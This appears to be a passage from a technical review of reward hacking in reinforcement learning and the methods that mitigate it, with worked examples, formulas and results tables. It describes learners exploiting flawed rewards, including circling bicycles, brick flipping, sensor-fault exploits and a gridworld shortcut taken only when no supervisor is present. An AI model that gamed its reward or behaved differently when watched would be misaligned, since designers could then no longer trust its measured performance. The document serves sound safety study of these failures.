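Equivalent rewards are useful because they let designers add shaping rewards without changing which policy is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) described a learner that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The bicycle was simulated, although the abstract calls this a real-world problem. In early experiments they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in lecture slides on reward shaping, the bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

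Suppose the circle has a radius of 30 metres, its centre is 100 metres from the goal, and the learner earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal. The table shows one lap without discounting, starting at the point farthest from the goal.

| Quarter of the lap | Distance to the goal | Approach rewarded, retreat ignored | Approach rewarded, retreat penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130 m to 104 m | 26 | 26 |
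| Second | 104 m to 70 m | 34 | 34 |
| Third | 70 m to 104 m | 0 | −34 |
| Fourth | 104 m to 130 m | 0 | −26 |
| Whole lap | Back to 130 m | 60 | 0 |

Riding straight to the goal from the same point would earn 130 points for progress, so three laps earn more under the faulty scheme. If the learner also loses a point for each metre it retreats, a lap earns nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. For the bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

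$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As $T$ grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on where the learner started, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot change how the policies rank. If we treat each quarter lap as one step and set $\gamma$ to 0.9, circling forever earns 130 points of shaping reward, and so does riding to the goal and staying there. The two returns then differ only by the reward for reaching the goal. In tasks that end after a fixed time, the designer also has to set the potential to zero at the end, or the first term will add more to the return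 for some final states than for others.

Ng's team also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later gave the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

The rule would have made the brick-flipping exploit nearly worthless. Popov's team gave a reward of 0.25 at every step where the brick seemed to be in the arm's grasp. If they had instead set the potential of that state to 0.25, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, turning the brick over would have added about 0.25 to the reward once and then subtracted 0.0025 at each later step.

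Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the original reward, so it also preserves any faults in that reward. If a boat's score already favours circling in a lagoon, a well-chosen potential will only help the boat learn to circle there sooner. A learner may also still fail to find the best policy in the time available.

### When the true return turns down

Optimising even a poor proxy often increases the true return at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true return can rise early in training and fall later. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. The paper treats training as movement through this solid, always in the direction that increases the proxy return fastest.

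Optimising a proxy reward can be pictured as a walk on a flat map. The proxy return rises fastest to the north, and the true return rises fastest 60° east of north. Each metre north adds 1 to the proxy return and 0.5 to the true return. The walker then reaches a wall, which marks the limit of what any policy can do. The best remaining way to raise the proxy return is to follow the wall 60° west of north. Each metre along it adds 0.5 to the proxy return but subtracts 0.5 from the true return. After one metre north and one along the wall, the proxy return has risen by 1.5 and the true return is back where it started.

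The true reward is less likely to fall when the proxy points in a similar direction. A fall becomes more likely as training continues, because the optimisation path meets more boundaries, and each turn it makes there may lead away from what the designers want. In the drawer example, the success rate also rose and then fell under harder optimisation, but there the exponential rule produced the pattern.

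Karwowski's team derive a rule for when to stop. The designer estimates $\theta$, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and ends training before the first step for which

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1}) - \tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert \tilde R \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in the visit counts. On the right, $\lVert \tilde R \rVert$ is the largest gain per unit possible without walls. On the map this is 1, and the sine of 60° is 0.87. Going north gains 1 per metre, so training continues. Following the wall gains only 0.5, so training stops there.

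If the angle is no more than $\theta$, stopping at this point ensures that the true return has not started to fall. However, the rule can stop training too early. If the true return had risen fastest 60° west of north, each metre along the wall would have added 1 to it, but the rule would still have stopped training.

The team tested this on small artificial worlds, including grids, a cliff edge and worlds with random transitions. They drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in varying proportions to make the proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also sacrificed some of the true reward. The average loss ranged from 10% in the random worlds to 44% at the cliff edge, and losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

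We can learn little about real robots from the figure of 19.3%, because engineers don't choose rewards at random. The rule is hard to apply outside small worlds, because visit counts are difficult to estimate and someone has to supply $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the rule may offer no protection.

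### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise the learner for moving away from a policy that already behaves acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a trusted policy of this kind, called the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the base policy's states and actions. Hacking occurs when a learner that optimises the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

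This definition is less strict than Skalse's and closer to what an engineer would worry about, but it can miss a problem. In the drawer experiment, training on a reward model raised both successes and wrong-drawer failures. If the true return counts only successes, it went up, so by this definition there was no hacking.

In return, the definition allows a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the trusted policy $\pi_0$, and let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. Returns here are averages per step, with later steps counting for less. Then

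$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the learner's visits have moved from the trusted policy's. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the learner spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ is the trusted policy's share, then

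$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy return has risen by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true return must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the true return may have fallen. If the learner does something that the trusted policy never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

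The penalty applies to where the learner goes as well as what it does there. The penalty that kept the Minecraft learner near human play compared only action probabilities, which can miss a slow drift. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, Laidlaw's team found that a policy could push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range by giving slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, even though its actions looked almost the same. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like the one above.

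Chi-squared divergence is also more sensitive than Kullback–Leibler divergence to states that the trusted policy rarely visits. If the learner spends 10% of its time in a state where the trusted policy spends 1%, that state adds 0.9 to $\chi^2$ and 0.23 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the trusted policy spends 0.01% of its time there, the contributions are about 100 and 0.69.

The team applied the penalty by training a second network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the trusted policy's, then lowering the reward where the two differed. They tested it on three of Pan's simulated tasks and on a gridworld in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler to make every tomato plant look watered. The table gives the true return, where higher is better. Each figure for a trained policy is the median of five runs, and figures for policies trained with a penalty use the penalty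 weight that worked best.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
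| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy did far worse than not training at all. The penalty on visits beat the penalty on actions in all four tasks, most clearly for glucose, where the penalty on actions did not improve on the trusted policy. But in the pandemic task, even the penalty on visits achieved only about a ninth of the improvement from training on the true reward. The comparison also makes both penalties look better than they would in practice, because picking the best weight requires the true return, which an engineer would not have.

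The theory suggests a weight, $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and an engineer could estimate $r$ by asking people to score a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour. This is more practical than the stopping rule, which requires the angle between the rewards across all possible behaviour. But the method needs a decent policy to begin with, which a robot learning from scratch doesn't have. It also discourages unfamiliar behaviour, whether it is an exploit or a discovery as good as Move 37.

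### How far ahead can a world model plan?

A policy trained in a learned simulator can do badly in reality even when the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts Skalse's definition to this case. A world model is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality.

Skalse's proof doesn't carry over directly to world models, because the return is a weighted sum of the rewards, whereas an error in the predicted consequences of one action also changes every step that follows. The paper instead uses the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. Such functions are so regular that two of them must rank all policies alike if no change of policy within one small region raises one and lowers the other. Therefore, unless a world model gives every policy the same return or ranks policies exactly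 as the real environment does, it is exploitable on any set of policies that contains such a region. Skalse's theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

The paper finds that the guarantee of an imperfect but harmless substitute does not extend to finite sets of policies. But its counterexample is benign, because every possible world model ranks the task's three policies correctly, however bad the model's predictions are.

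Since some wrong rankings are unavoidable, the paper asks how to keep them small. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the model's worst error, meaning the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong outcomes for any state and action. Let $\varepsilon$ be the disagreement that the designer can tolerate. The safe horizon is

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

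The learner's effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. If this is at most $H$, one policy cannot be better than another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model while being worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality.

With a tolerance of 1 point and a worst error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. At 50 milliseconds a step, as in the brick-stacking simulation, that is about half a second. Planning 101 steps ahead, about ten times as far, requires a worst error of 0.01%, which is 100 times smaller. Shortening the horizon is easier than improving the model that much, but it may stop the learner from solving tasks whose rewards come late.

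One badly wrong prediction is enough to make $\delta$ large for a learned simulator. The vanishing fireballs in the Doom world model suggest that its worst error was close to 1. If so, the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 point would be only 2 steps.

The formula gives the exact disagreement for the worst possible world, but the disagreement is smaller in most worlds. In two of the paper's small examples, the discount factor was 0.9, so no return could exceed 10, and the worst errors were 0.81 and 0.64. The formula allowed disagreements of up to 8.8 and 8.5 points, but the largest that occurred were 0.66 and 4.35.

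## What do engineers do about reward hacking, and how well does it work?

Engineers usually write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, then revise the reward and train again. Few calculate a stopping point or a safe planning horizon before training. In a survey of 24 experts reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

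Watching an agent's behaviour works against exploits that are easy to see. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving and found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because the designers had already noticed any and removed them through tuning. A subtler loophole remained in a racing game, where the reward encouraged the car to keep to the centre of the track, so it missed the best racing line.

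### What experts get wrong

Booth's team gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to train a simulated creature on a small grid. The grid had food in one corner and water in another. At each step the creature had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The goal was to maximize how many of its 200 steps it spent not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm and wrote a reward by giving a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

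Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

The creature could earn more reward by staying at the water than by going to eat. On that participant's grid, the food could be 9 steps from the water. Suppose the creature reaches the food without getting thirsty, eats for 10 steps, becomes thirsty and walks back. The trip earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps, whereas drinking for 28 steps earns up to 8.4. Like 83% of the participants, this one had ranked the states by how good each seemed. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

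Many participants also fitted their reward too closely to one learner. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, the reward one participant submitted scored 1,031 on the true task, while an earlier attempt scored 138,092.

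In a separate experiment, the team ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a learner did with each, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. An engineer who revises a reward until one learner behaves well therefore can't assume it will work with other settings. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers also train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which would give the learner more time to find an exploit.

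### Checking the reward before training

Engineers can find some faults in a reward function with simple arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared two imagined trips, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the driving rewards, and seven of those gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

For a finer test, they calculated how many crashes each reward would tolerate. A reward treats driving and staying parked as equally good when

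$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

where $G$ is the return of a trip and $p$ is the share of trips that succeed. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 1 point per kilometre and a crash costs 20 points. Staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 10 and crashing halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15, so $p$ is 0.6. Three successful trips and two crashes cover 40 km, so this reward tolerates a crash every 20 km. To tolerate no more than one every 100,000 km, the penalty would have to be 100,000 points.

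The team roughly estimated that even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still count as acceptable. But if the penalty for crashing is very large, a learner that still drives badly may earn the most reward by never moving. The team suggests starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty as the driving improves.

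Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Potential-based shaping would have guaranteed that the added rewards didn't change which policy was best, but of these 13 papers, none of the eight that the team studied most closely discussed such a guarantee.

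These checks require someone to think of the right comparison. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's rankings agree with a person's preferences, but warns that the measure may mislead if the stated preferences aren't what the person really believes. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that searches for situations that expose a bad reward. In one, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, a situation that simple measures of difficulty rated as easy. The method helped simulated designers recover better rewards, but it isn't yet clear how much it would help real ones.

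### Rewards written by language models

Language models can automate the cycle of writing a reward function, training a policy on it and revising it. In Eureka, a system from NVIDIA, GPT-4 reads a task description and the simulator's code and writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one, keeps the reward whose policy does best on the task, and prompts GPT-4 to improve it. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka designed rewards at the level of human experts in 83% of 29 environments.

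*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of the process for a simulated arm that had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The model then revised the best reward using statistics on how each of its parts, such as reaching and pressing, had changed during training.

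The search as a whole looks for

$$R^* \in \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces from reward $R$, and $F$ is the score used to choose between policies. The learner optimises $R$, and the search over rewards optimises $F$, so a flaw in either can lead to hacking. Suppose one reward in 50 happens to produce a policy that earns the top score by exploiting a flaw in $F$. The chance of including such a reward is 15% with eight candidates and 55% with 40, and the search will then select it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes a related point, that Eureka cannot decide for itself what counts as good performance.

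Later systems choose candidates differently. Before training on a new reward, CARD checks whether the reward ranks earlier successes above earlier failures. REvolve keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of just the best one. RDA has no access to the benchmark score, so it uses a vision-language model to evaluate images of each attempt. *A Bird's-Eye View* compared six methods under matched conditions and found that REvolve did best overall, while the others were hard to rank. Only four of 30 design choices clearly helped, and those were simple, such as saving the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked.

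Two of the researchers then watched recordings of the policies. In HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs when they were supposed to walk or crawl. In another simulation, a robot that had to scratch a patient's arm scored well but at one point pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg, which would have caused a real person severe pain.

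The benchmark's own reward had similar faults. The researchers wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these scored well on it. The study therefore gives clear examples of exploits but doesn't show whether rewards written by language models are easier to hack than rewards written by people. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) classifies the ways rewards written by language models go wrong and proposes a quick diagnostic check to use when revising them.

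Replacing the benchmark score with a judge that watches video might not have caught the problem. People's ratings of whether a task was complete correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on tabletop tasks, but at only 0.36 on assistance tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Contact force and exact walking speed are hard to see, so the researchers recommend giving the judge such measurements along with the images.

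### Demonstrations and corrections

Training hundreds of policies to compare rewards is seldom practical on a physical robot. An engineer can instead help one learner find the intended solution. HIL-SERL does this with demonstrations and an operator who takes over during training to correct the robot, and it reached near-perfect success on precise physical tasks within a few hours. Wan and colleagues explain that both the demonstrations and the corrections go into the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the learner repeatedly trains.

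Each entry in a replay buffer usually records what the robot observed, what it did, the reward and what it observed next. A correction therefore gives the learner an example of good behaviour in the situation where its own policy was about to fail. The learner doesn't have to find the intended solution by chance, so this approach works best against exploits that a learner adopts because they are easy to find. Popov's arm, for example, might never have learned to flip the brick if its replay buffer had held successful stacks, because stacking probably earned more reward.

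But corrections don't change the reward, so they offer less protection against an exploit that earns a higher return than the intended behaviour. Suppose a camera-based classifier gives a reward of 1 when it detects success, and the discount factor is 0.99. A demonstration that succeeds at step 100 has a return of 0.37. If the robot finds a pose at step 20 that the classifier wrongly labels a success, the return is 0.83, and further training will favour the pose. The operator can interrupt only if the mistake is visible. An operator who watches through the classifier's camera may make the same mistake, like the people who thought a simulated claw was holding an object.

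Continuous supervision also takes a lot of human time. Wan and colleagues describe systems that reduce this time by having the robot ask for help. ThriftyDAgger, which researchers tested in simulation and on a physical robot, asks for help when the robot's situation is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, within a limit on how often a person can intervene. It could miss a well-practised exploit, because the situation would be familiar and the robot's own estimates would predict success.

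HACO, a method tested in simulated driving, discourages the learner from relying on a supervisor's interventions. This should encourage the learner to drive properly without help, but the method also treats a lack of interventions as a sign of good behaviour, so a policy could do well if its mistakes were hard for the supervisor to notice.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, but a robot may later encounter others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer wrote it for.

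In the standard example, a robot has to cross open ground, and its reward subtracts 1 point for every square it enters. The designer tested the reward on maps with only grass and dirt. On a new map, the direct route has 6 squares, 3 of them lava, and the detour around the lava has 10. The written reward gives −6 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, so an ordinary robot drives through the lava.

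A robot that uses inverse reward design considers other rewards the designer might have meant. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true reward $R$ after the robot has seen the written reward $\tilde R$:

$$P(R \mid \tilde R) \;\propto\; P(\tilde R \mid R)\, P(R)$$

$P(\tilde R \mid R)$ is high if optimising the written reward $\tilde R$ on the designer's test maps would also have produced good results under the true reward $R$. Those maps had no lava, so a true penalty of 1 point per lava square fits the written reward just as well as a penalty of 100. The robot should therefore remain as uncertain about the lava penalty as it was before it received the written reward.

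If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that lava carries a 100-point penalty, the average penalty for the direct route is about 9.0 points, still less than the detour's 10. A robot that minimised its average penalty would drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell's team therefore use risk-averse planning, in which the robot plans for the worst plausible penalty. The direct route's penalty is then 303 points, so the robot takes the detour.

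The same caution would make the robot avoid a harmless red carpet it had never seen. The robot also has to be able to tell lava from grass. The inference relies on the reward working in the situations the designer considered, but the reward that led Popov's arm to flip a brick didn't work in those situations.

The experiment with the hungry creature suggests how often this assumption might hold. Twenty-five of the 30 participants submitted rewards that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 of those rewards worked in every layout. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, since many rewards were right in simple cases and wrong in others. The other five participants' rewards were wrong even in the simple cases, so a robot that relied on them there would have drawn the wrong conclusions.

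### Screening experience before learning from it

Another approach is to accept that the reward may sometimes be wrong and control which rewarded experiences the learner trains on. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) have the learner predict how a new experience would change its behaviour before adding it to the replay buffer.

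The learner first trains on data that contain no hacking, and from these it learns a model of the reward, $R_\psi$, and an estimate of future return, $Q_\theta$. When it later receives a reward very different from the model's prediction, it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it. The learner then runs each copy's policy for $n$ steps and scores it by its current standards:

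$$\hat G_n = R_\psi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R_\psi(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_\psi(s_{n-1},a_{n-1}) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n)$$

The learner keeps an experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the copy that didn't. Suppose a running robot usually earns about 5 points a step but gets 235 when its nose is near the ground, because a sensor fails there. The copy that trains on this experience learns to run nose-down. The reward model was not trained on the bonus, so its scores don't include it. If running nose-down slows the robot, that copy scores lower and the learner discards the experience.

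The team added false rewards to three simulated robots and tested the method on them. The table shows training times with and without the check.

| Simulated robot | What triggers the false reward | False reward | Ordinary training | Training with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a jointed arm | Keeping its tip in a small region for 15 steps | 50, once | 75 min | 135 min |
| Ant, a four-legged walker | Contact force above 400 at a speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force | 68 min | 206 min |
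| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Front tip below −0.23 at a speed above 6 | 1 per millimetre below zero | 65 min | 272 min |

The false rewards for the ant and the cheetah imitate sensor failures, and the one for the arm imitates a button that tampers with the reward. These rewards are large. The ant, for example, gets at least 4,000 points whenever it triggers the fault. Over ten runs with each robot, learners that used the check performed about as well on the true task as learners trained on the true reward. The cheetah's average was slightly lower, but within the margin of error.

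However, a simpler method did about as well on all three robots. The researchers trained a reward model on data from random actions, froze it, and trained the learner on its predictions instead of the observed rewards. The check mattered more in a gridworld where a shortcut brought a penalty only when a supervisor was present. There, the learner exploited errors in the frozen reward model, while the method with the check still did as well as training on the true reward.

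Both methods depend on initial data without hacking. Random actions provided this data for the simulated robots, because they were unlikely to combine high speed with the right contact force or posture. In the gridworlds, random actions quickly triggered the exploits, so the researchers had to collect the data in a version with the exploit removed. Without this data, the learner did no better than an ordinary one in the gridworld where they tested this. The method would therefore be poorly suited to exploits that are easy to find by chance, such as flipping a brick.

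Opryshko and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the estimated return of either copy is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the learner will reject any experience that lowers the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. When the learner can run its test attempts accurately, this error is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors in the reward model and in the estimate of future return. In the gridworlds, $\gamma$ was 0.95 and $n$ was 30. If $\varepsilon_R$ were 0.1 and $\varepsilon_Q$ were 2, the bound would be about 2.0, so the guarantee would cover only losses of more than 4 points.

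The guarantee helps little if the reward model has learned the wrong goal. The researchers give the example of the boat that circled for points. If the model learns from early data that hitting targets is good, circling will pass the check. Using the method on a physical robot would also require an accurate world model for the test attempts, or time to run them on the machine. The team used the simulator for all three robots and tried a learned world model in only one gridworld.

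### Checking with a measure that training did not use

Whichever method engineers choose, they need a measure of success that was not used in training. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping reward and reporting both. If a car crashes often but earns a high return, the reward is probably flawed, whereas a low return may mean the car has not learned to drive. Of the eight papers with shaping rewards that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only three reported the return.

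Recording different kinds of failure as well as the success rate helps engineers notice reward hacking. In the drawer experiment, only a separate count of wrong-drawer failures revealed the problem. On a physical robot, someone still has to measure the true result. A second camera may help, but detecting a painful amount of pressure requires a force sensor.

Engineers also need to check the camera view before they trust a score. In the study of automated reward design, a vision-language model confidently graded recordings that did not show the important part of the task. People noticed this when they watched them, and the researchers re-rendered the recordings from better angles. Liang and colleagues found the same weakness in the evaluators they tested.

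Engineers can also score a finished policy with several reward models that it never trained on. This should expose exploits that work on only one model. If two reward models each accept 10% of exploits and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. But if they make the same mistakes, both may accept 10%. In the drawer experiment, Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so using one to check the other would have caught few of those failures. A direct measurement of the drawer would have been a better check.

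According to Wan and colleagues, researchers validate such judges in three ways. They compare a judge's scores with human labels on a fixed set of recordings, measure how well a policy performs after training on the scores, or search for behaviour that the judge scores wrongly. The search is the closest of these to what a reinforcement learner does, and it can reveal errors that don't appear in the fixed recordings.

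The table compares the main methods. The last column covers tests of each method, some of which did not test whether the method stops hacking.

| Method | Gap it addresses | Main cost | Tested on hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising the reward and retraining | Flawed reward that someone has noticed | A new training run for each revision | Controlled study in a gridworld only |
| Comparing returns before training | Flawed reward or missing penalty | Someone must think of the right comparison | No, applied to published rewards |
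| Rewards written by language models | Rewards that are slow to write or hard to learn from | Many training runs | Exploits studied in simulation |
| Demonstrations and live corrections | Intended solution that is hard to find | An operator's time | Yes |
| Inverse reward design | Situations the designer left out | Excessive caution | Not in the original tests |
| Modification-considering value learning | Corrupted measurement or false reward | 1.8 to 4.2 times the training time on simulated robots | No |
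| Scoring with unseen reward models | Errors particular to one reward model | Running extra models, which may share errors | No direct test |
| Re-rendering with other objects put back | Reward model that credits the wrong object | A simulator that can reset every object | Yes, after training in simulation |
| Adding the learner's images to a classifier's failures | Classifier that accepts false successes | Real successes may score lower | Unclear |
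| Side-effect penalties | Surroundings missing from the reward | Tuning, and a choice of baseline | No |
| Early stopping | Proxy that diverges under optimisation | Some of the true reward | No |
| Potential-based shaping | Shaping reward that changes the best policy | Choosing a suitable potential | The guarantee is a proof |
| Domain randomisation | Flaws that vary between simulators | Policies may become overcautious | Yes, for transfer from simulation |
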